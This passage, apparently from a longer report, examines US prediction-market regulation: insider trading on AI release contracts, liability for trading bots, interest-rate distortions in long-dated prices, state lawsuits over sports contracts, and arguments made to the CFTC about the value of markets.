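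A lab that trades on its own plans is a harder case, because it isn't taking anyone else's information. Commodity law has long allowed businesses to hedge using what they know about their own operations, such as a grain company's knowledge of its harvest. But a lab can choose its launch date, which gives it a control over the outcome that a grain company doesn't have over the size of its harvest. If the lab bought "no" on a release by a given date and then delayed the release to profit, the CFTC would have good grounds for a manipulation case. Kalshi's rules also forbid trading by anyone who has material non-public information about an event or can influence it.

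In February 2026, OpenAI confirmed to Wired that it had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. The same month, Kalshi announced that it had fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast about $20,000 and suspended him for two years over trades on the star's videos. The CFTC then warned in a notice that such trades can also violate its own rules.

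An insider's trade moves the price towards the truth, which is useful to anyone who only wants a forecast, but the people on the other side of the trade lose money. If they expect insiders in every release market, they will trade less or demand better prices, and the market will be less useful when no insider is trading.

A new reporting rule should make insider trading somewhat easier to catch. The CFTC announced it on 23 November, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). The rule covers certain "fully collateralized" event contracts, in which each side deposits its maximum possible loss before trading. According to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026), it moves these contracts to the reporting system for futures from 29 January 2027 and requires exchanges to collect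 data on traders' identities.

Investigators can use that data to connect a well-timed purchase to a person. They would still have to find out where the person works and what they knew, and an engineer can tell a friend who then makes the trade. The rule also does little about trades on offshore sites where customers use blockchain wallets without giving a name.

The proposal of 3 December concerns how exchanges attract customers. It would limit advertising and the use of influencers and credit cards. Gayed reports that it would also restrict "risk-free" trading bonuses and the display of prices as bookmaker-style odds. The limit on odds would help forecasting, because prices in cents are easier to read as probabilities. The effect of the marketing limits is harder to predict. Casual traders make prices noisier, but their losses also pay better-informed people to do research. The proposal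 could change after public comment.

### Bots that trade

The law treats a trading bot as its owner's tool, so the person or company that holds the account answers for the trades. The Commodity Exchange Act already prohibits "spoofing" (placing orders with the intent to cancel them) and "wash trades" (in which one owner in effect trades with themselves to create false activity). Software can easily do both, and an owner with several bots would need to keep them from trading with each other.

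A bot that trades on inside information could expose its owner to liability under Rule 180.1, which covers reckless as well as deliberate conduct. If a lab employee gives a bot access to their work email and lets it trade on Kalshi, the bot could read about a launch date and buy contracts on it. The employee did not choose the trade and may not know about it, but setting up the bot that way looks reckless. No CFTC decision appears to address this, so a court would have to decide how the rule applies.

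Founders of companies that run AI trading bots reported in July 2026 that the bots were profitable, but people whose bots lose money have less reason to talk about it. Even if the profits are real, they show only that the bots beat other traders in the markets they chose, after fees. A bot could do that by reacting to news a few seconds before other traders, without being good at forecasting AI over the next five years.

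If bots become a large share of traders, prices could react to news faster without becoming much more accurate. Many bots would probably run on the same few models and use the same news. A hundred of them buying the same contract could look like broad agreement when their trades were closer to a single forecast than to a hundred independent ones.

### Why long-range prices go wrong

A buyer on an exchange pays at once and may wait years for the payout. Suppose an event is certain to happen, the contract pays $1 in five years, and money earns 4% a year elsewhere. If the exchange pays no interest, the contract is worth

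$1 ÷ 1.04⁵ = $0.82

A price of 82 cents would look like an 82% chance, although everyone knew that the event would happen.

The distortion is worse for unlikely events. Suppose a trader thinks some AI disaster has a 5% chance of happening within five years. To this trader today, "yes" is worth about 4 cents (5% of 82 cents) and "no" is worth about 78 cents (95% of 82 cents). Since "yes" and "no" together cost $1, "no" costs less than 78 cents only when "yes" costs more than 22 cents. When "yes" costs between 4 and 22 cents, the trader has no reason to buy either side.

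| Trader's estimate | Prices of "yes" at which the trader stays out |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 to 22 cents |
| 50% | 41 to 59 cents |
| 95% | 78 to 96 cents |

The price could therefore stay at 20 cents for years even if traders believed the chance of disaster was 5%. Reading that price as a 20% chance would be a serious mistake.

Paying interest on positions can fix much of this. In 2024 Kalshi began paying interest on cash and open positions, at a variable rate that started around 4%. In 2025 Polymarket began paying a similar reward for holding positions in a short list of long-dated markets, mostly political ones. If an exchange pays the full market rate on the value of a position, the discount disappears. If it pays 3% while money earns 4% elsewhere, the certain dollar is worth about 95 cents, a much smaller error than with no interest.

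Interest doesn't draw traders to long contracts if they expect to earn far more than 4% by moving their money between short ones. It also doesn't make a contract on human extinction work, because a trader who correctly bought "yes" could never collect.

### The states' lawsuits over sports

The greatest legal threat to the exchanges comes from their sports contracts rather than their AI contracts. Several states say sports contracts are ordinary sports betting and need a state gambling licence. Kalshi says they are swaps, which only the CFTC may regulate.

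Kalshi lost twice in 2026 in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada, California and other western states. Sieroty reports that in the Nevada case the court held that Kalshi's sports contracts are wagers rather than swaps, and sent the question of election contracts back to a lower court. In September the court found that two California tribes were likely to succeed in arguing that the contracts violate federal law governing gambling on tribal land. Earlier in the year, the Third Circuit had sided with Kalshi in a New Jersey case.

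Havemann now argues that the December rule makes the Nevada ruling moot. The court had read the old Rule 40.11 as a complete ban on contracts involving gaming, and the new version is not one. That addresses part of the ruling, but the court also held that the contracts are not swaps, and a change to Rule 40.11 doesn't settle that. Kalshi plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. According to ReadWrite's *Event Contracts* (2026), states, the National Football League and others were already urging the Supreme Court in October to review sports contracts.

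A final defeat would hurt AI markets even if the court discussed only sports. In at least some states, Kalshi would lose its sports contracts, which make up more than half of its trading. Some customers who came for sports but also trade other contracts would leave, and the exchange would have less money to spend on small markets such as those on AI benchmarks.

The legal effect would depend on the court's reasons. A narrow ruling that sports bets are a special case would not affect AI contracts. A ruling that swaps must have a close connection to business would probably protect a contract on a major model release, which can affect share prices and suppliers' orders, but might endanger a contract on leaderboard rankings. Any contract that fell outside the definition of a swap could lose its federal protection from state gambling laws, some of which are very broad. New Hampshire's law, which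 the CFTC cites, defines gambling as risking something of value on a future event outside one's control or influence, a definition that fits bets on AI models as well as bets on sports.

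## What forecasters told the CFTC about the value of markets

The special rule lets the CFTC prohibit a contract only after finding it contrary to the public interest, so the commission has repeatedly had to ask what value prediction markets have. It invited comments in 2022 and 2023 on Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress, in 2024 on its plan to ban whole categories of contracts, and twice in 2026 on the new rule. The eight letters that set out the main arguments are about elections and sports, and none mentions AI, so applying their arguments to AI forecasts is an inference.

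### Prices that people use without trading

When Jason Furman worked on economic policy in the Obama White House, he and his colleagues looked at prediction markets to judge the chance of a government shutdown or a debt-limit showdown. Furman (2022), by then a Harvard professor, gave this as one reason to approve Kalshi's contracts. He also described an energy firm trying to price fuel for delivery in two years. The firm can estimate demand from weather data, but it has little hard data on whether Congress will change environmental law. The odds on who will control Congress help it estimate that chance, and it can read them without buying a contract.

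Furman preferred markets to polls for economists trying to measure the effect of a single event, because market prices can move at once. A model built on polls reflects a debate or a Supreme Court ruling only when new polls come in, perhaps weeks later, and by then other events have made its effect harder to isolate.

In the 2024 round, Bednarz, Schulman and Despain Zhou (2024), writing for a nonprofit law firm, opposed the proposed ban on behalf of commenters including the journalist Maxim Lott and Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten. Lott's website, ElectionBettingOdds.com, republishes market odds and has had more than 20 million visitors since 2015, most of whom have presumably never traded. Candidates whose odds stood between 70% and 80% won 75% of the time. Bednarz and colleagues also quoted a 2022 letter in which academics called a market forecast of the midterms "a vastly superior alternative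 to polling and punditry". The academics included Robert Shiller, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasting.

This is a good case for publishing probabilities, but a weaker one for letting people trade for dollars. One of the most striking examples in the 2024 letter is a play-money market on Covid cases that Lott publicised in March 2020. It pointed to a much worse spread than official estimates did.

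Opponents answered that prices can also mislead people who don't trade. Better Markets (2022), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, cited a laboratory experiment in which well-funded manipulators distorted a market's prices so much that people who relied on them did no better than by guessing at random.

Both sides cited the same case from 2012, when a single trader on Intrade, an exchange based in Ireland, spent heavily on contracts for Mitt Romney to win the presidency. In *Comment to CFTC on Election Gaming*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen in the 2023 round, Holman said the trader had falsely propped Romney up as the likely winner. Chougule (2022) and eight co-signers had cited the same trades as evidence that observers notice manipulation and that it rarely lasts.

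David Rothschild, an economist who studied the trades with Rajiv Sethi, gives a less comforting account in *Comment on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The trader spent millions supporting the price through Election Day, apparently because he or she valued the impression it created more than the money. Manipulation may therefore last through an election even when observers can spot it.

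Chougule and his co-signers conceded that markets with little money and few polls are more exposed to manipulation. On PredictIt, a fake poll pushed the contract on Senator Debbie Stabenow's re-election from 78 cents to as low as 63, and the contract ended the day at 70. A thinly traded AI contract would probably have the same weakness.

In the 2026 round, Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group writing with ten others, cited Columbia University research that attributed about a quarter of Polymarket's volume to fraudulent trades such as wash trades. That is a good reason to distrust the volume figures but less of a reason to distrust the prices, since people trading with themselves can create volume without moving the price.

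### Forecasts for people who plan for global risks

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, had funded Chougule's group and the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Foretold. The group argued that such funders need accurate probabilities to decide where money will do the most good. For example, the value of a private grant for pandemic preparedness depends partly on whether the government will pay for the same work, which depends partly on who controls Congress.

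The group used a prediction market to set its budget for legal and expert help with the letter. The market, on the offshore site Insight Prediction, put the chance that Kalshi would be able to offer election markets by late October 2022 at 30%.

Some signers had a stake in the outcome. Chougule was a consultant to Insight Prediction, and all three of Manifold's cofounders signed. Metaculus did not sign. According to the letter, Manifold chose play money because of regulatory uncertainty, which is some evidence that CFTC policy shaped the site's design from the start.

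The contracts were indirectly linked to the global risks the group named, which were pandemics, nuclear safety and climate change. The odds on who will control the House, for example, give very little information about whether a pandemic will happen. The group's more direct examples were Metaculus's pandemic forecasts and an internal market at Google with more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees, neither of which ran on a registered exchange.

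The group's better argument for real money was that difficult forecasts take a lot of work. It estimated that a good forecast on a complex topic might take tens to hundreds of hours, and the forecasting company Good Judgment paid $50 to $100 an hour. At the lower rate, 100 hours costs $5,000. A large market can pay that to whoever does the research well, without anyone hiring them first, but a market with only a few thousand dollars in it can't.

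None of the opponents' letters discusses planning for global risks, but Demand Progress raised an objection that applies to contracts on catastrophes. Until an English law banned the practice in 1774, anyone could insure a stranger's life and profit from the death. The groups argued that prediction markets recreate this problem, and pointed to $54 million in bets on the death of Iran's Supreme Leader.

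Chougule's group knew that users of Augur, a blockchain-based market, had created assassination markets on famous people soon after its launch. The group took this as a reason to bring trading onto regulated exchanges, where someone can police it. That is a reasonable answer for elections, but it doesn't help a planner who wants a market price on the chance of a terrorist attack, because the CFTC would probably prohibit that contract on a regulated exchange.

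### Hedging or gambling

In 2022 and 2023 the commission was still applying the economic purpose test, so commenters wrote at length about hedging. Furman argued that millions of businesses are exposed to changes in control of Congress and have no simple way to insure against them. He added that a market with pure speculators can still serve these businesses, because the speculators take the other side of their trades.

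Better Markets replied that control of Congress is a poor stand-in for any particular policy. A party can win an election on a promise of tax reform and then fail to pass it. Suppose a company would lose $1 million if a new tax passed. The party that wants the tax has a 50% chance of winning, and if it wins, a 40% chance of passing the tax. The company spends $200,000 on contracts that pay $400,000 if the party wins.

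| What happens | Chance | Result without contracts | Result with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party wins and passes the tax | 20% | −$1,000,000 | −$800,000 |
| Party wins but the tax fails | 30% | $0 | +$200,000 |
| Party loses | 50% | $0 | −$200,000 |

The average loss is $200,000 with or without the hedge. The hedge lowers the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results vary, from $400,000 to about $346,000. A contract on the tax itself would lower it far more. Furman answered that a business facing many possible laws at once can hedge against them more easily with one contract on Congress than with a separate contract on each law.

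Kalshi also planned to limit each trader to a $25,000 position, too little for the company in this example. Better Markets concluded that the contracts would be useless to all but the smallest businesses. Chougule's group agreed that the limit was too low and wanted the commission to raise it.

The same group looked for hedging on existing markets and admitted that it was "relatively rare". Its best example was someone who staked more than $100,000 on whether the Tokyo Olympics would take place, in a pattern that looked like insurance against cancellation. It also found people using Kalshi to hedge their student loan payments. These cases show that hedging is possible, but their rarity supports Better Markets' claim that most users were not hedging.

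Better Markets called this kind of trading gambling, arguing that skill helps traders but also helps poker players. In 2026, Demand Progress argued that a corn farmer can use futures to protect against a fall in prices, but nobody hedges anything by betting on a quarterback's statistics. The groups said that sports account for 89% of Kalshi's fee revenue and that 70% of users lose money.

In 2024, the forecasters who defended election markets were largely willing to give up sports contracts, which now bring in most of Kalshi's revenue. Bednarz and colleagues called sporting events "purely recreational" and accepted that contracts on them would be used only for gambling. They distinguished sports from events that affect people who are neither taking part nor betting. They would also have let the commission prohibit contracts on trivia, such as how many times Donald Trump would tweet in a week.

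### The risk to elections

Holman mainly feared that people with large bets on an election would try to change the result. They might give more to outside campaign groups, intimidate election officials or refuse to accept a loss. He thought that even if nobody tried, large-scale betting would strengthen the public's belief that money decides elections.

Chougule's group searched for cases of people interfering with an election to win a bet and found nothing similar in markets on Congress. The nearest case involved Andrew Yang, a 2020 presidential candidate, who received death threats from a trader who had bet on how many times he would tweet. The group also learned that aides to a candidate in the 2016 primaries had bet on their own side to get better press coverage.

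This is weak evidence about a large exchange. Much of it came from PredictIt, which capped each trader's investment in a contract at $850, while Kalshi's proposed limit was almost 30 times higher. Britain is a better comparison. Bednarz and colleagues noted that it has allowed regulated betting on elections since 1963 without damage to the integrity of its elections. They also argued that companies, campaigners and voters already have far more at stake in an election than a trader would. That seems right for control of Congress, but it is much less convincing for a minor race or any event that one person can decide.

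### Judging a market by its design

Rothschild's July 2026 letter starts from that difference. He argues that the risk of manipulation comes from how an exchange sets up a market and what its operator earns from it, so two contracts on the same event can carry very different risks. He therefore argues that the commission should focus its public-interest review mainly on a market's design rather than the event's category.

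He reasons that people cheat when they expect to gain more than they expect to lose by being caught. Suppose an insider could make $50,000 on a contract and sees a 10% chance of a $200,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $20,000, so the insider expects to profit by cheating. If the exchange limits the profit to $500, the insider expects to lose money by cheating.

A limit like this works only if each person has one account, so Rothschild suggests that exchanges verify identities. Demand Progress cites six newly created accounts that made $1.2 million on the timing of US airstrikes against Iran. Rothschild also suggests tighter limits where an event is easy to influence, and he wants operators to earn more from accurate forecasts than from trading volume. He leaves the exact limits to the commission and the exchanges.

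Limiting how much traders can make from a contract discourages research as well as cheating, because someone who can make only $500 won't spend 100 hours studying it. Rothschild proposes paying or scoring people directly for accuracy in small markets, which would make those markets more like Metaculus tournaments.

His other main request was a light regulatory path for nonprofit markets and for small markets that exist to produce information. He named Manifold and Hypermind (a forecasting company with its own prediction market) as candidates. The commission could define the path by some combination of nonprofit status, a research purpose, verified users, small stakes and public data. These markets would still have oversight but would no longer depend on a staff letter that the CFTC could try to withdraw.

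Manifold would not fit this path well, because it is a company and may not need the CFTC's permission to run play-money markets. The path would matter more if Manifold wanted to offer cash again, or if a university wanted to run a small real-money market on AI.

### A test on sports

Rothschild also tested whether the public learns anything new from sports prices. He compared Polymarket's last prices before each game with an Elo model, which rates each team, updates the ratings after every game and converts the gap between two teams' ratings into a win probability. In the standard version, a team rated 100 points above its opponent has a 64% chance of winning. Rothschild's model also accounted for margin of victory. He used settings from published research and trained the model only on earlier seasons.

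He scored both with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| League | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball (MLB, 2025) | 557 | Model 0.2356, market 0.2389 |
| American football (NFL, 2024) | 272 | Statistical tie |
| Ice hockey (NHL, 2024–25) | 491 | Statistical tie |
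| Basketball (NBA) | Not stated | Small but significant market advantage |

The baseball scores are close to each other and not far below 0.25, so neither method was much better than tossing a coin. Rothschild reports no significant advantage for the market in baseball, which doesn't show that the model was better. He attributes the market's whole advantage in basketball to injury reports and rest days, public information that his model ignored.

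For sports, then, the prices added little to what anyone could work out from free data. Rothschild has run this test only on prices from before the game. The baseball sample is less than a quarter of a full season, and he doesn't explain how he chose it.

Rothschild expects markets to do better where information is scattered among many people, including in politics, policy and "scientific and technological milestones", but his letter has no tests in these areas. The PNAS study of a million forecasts found that the platforms were broadly calibrated, but calibration alone doesn't show that they beat a simple model.

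A similar test for AI would need its own simple model. For a contract on which lab will top a leaderboard next month, the model could assume that the current leader stays there. For a benchmark score, it could extend the recent trend. If prices did no better than the model, the market would give the public very little information. Information about AI release dates is scattered, as Rothschild describes, but much of it is held by employees who may not legally trade on it.

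### How the commission responded

After two rounds of letters on Kalshi's contracts, the commission still doubted that the contracts were useful for hedging and feared misinformation. It prohibited them in September 2023, despite the argument about people who read prices without trading. In the 2024 proposal, as Bednarz and colleagues quote it, the commission conceded only that a ban might deprive the public of some "limited informational value" outside the markets it regulates.

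By 2026 the CFTC had moved much closer to the forecasters' position. Akin Gump's *CFTC Receives Extensive Feedback on Prediction Markets Rulemaking* (2026) describes several commenters asking for a case-by-case test much like the one the commission later adopted. The June proposal's factor on price discovery and information aggregation is also close to what Furman and the academics asked for in 2022.

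According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*, the commission now regards elections and awards as contests, not gaming. The public-interest factors therefore don't apply to ordinary election contracts or contracts on AI releases. They apply to contracts on sports, war and crime. Oddly, this means the commission has accepted an argument about the value of forecasts mainly for contracts that the forecasters weren't defending.

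Sports is by far the largest of those categories. Gayed reports that the final rule puts sports trading at about $6 billion in December 2025, across 1.55 million customer accounts. Rothschild wanted the commission to apply the information factor strictly and recognise that these contracts may add little. Instead, the final rule distinguishes sports contracts by how easy they are to manipulate. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) says the rule treats individual actions during a game as riskier than broad outcomes. This agrees with Rothschild's view that events that are easy to influence need closer scrutiny, although the commission had already drawn the distinction in June, before his July letter.

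His request for a small-market path seems to have failed. He complained in July that the proposal mentioned academic markets only as history, and CoinLab's account of the final rule includes no separate path for them. The rule was unlikely to create one anyway, because Rule 40.11 governs which contracts a registered exchange may list, while a small market's main problem is the cost of registering. A university wanting to run a real-money market on AI milestones would probably still have to ask CFTC staff for a no-action letter.
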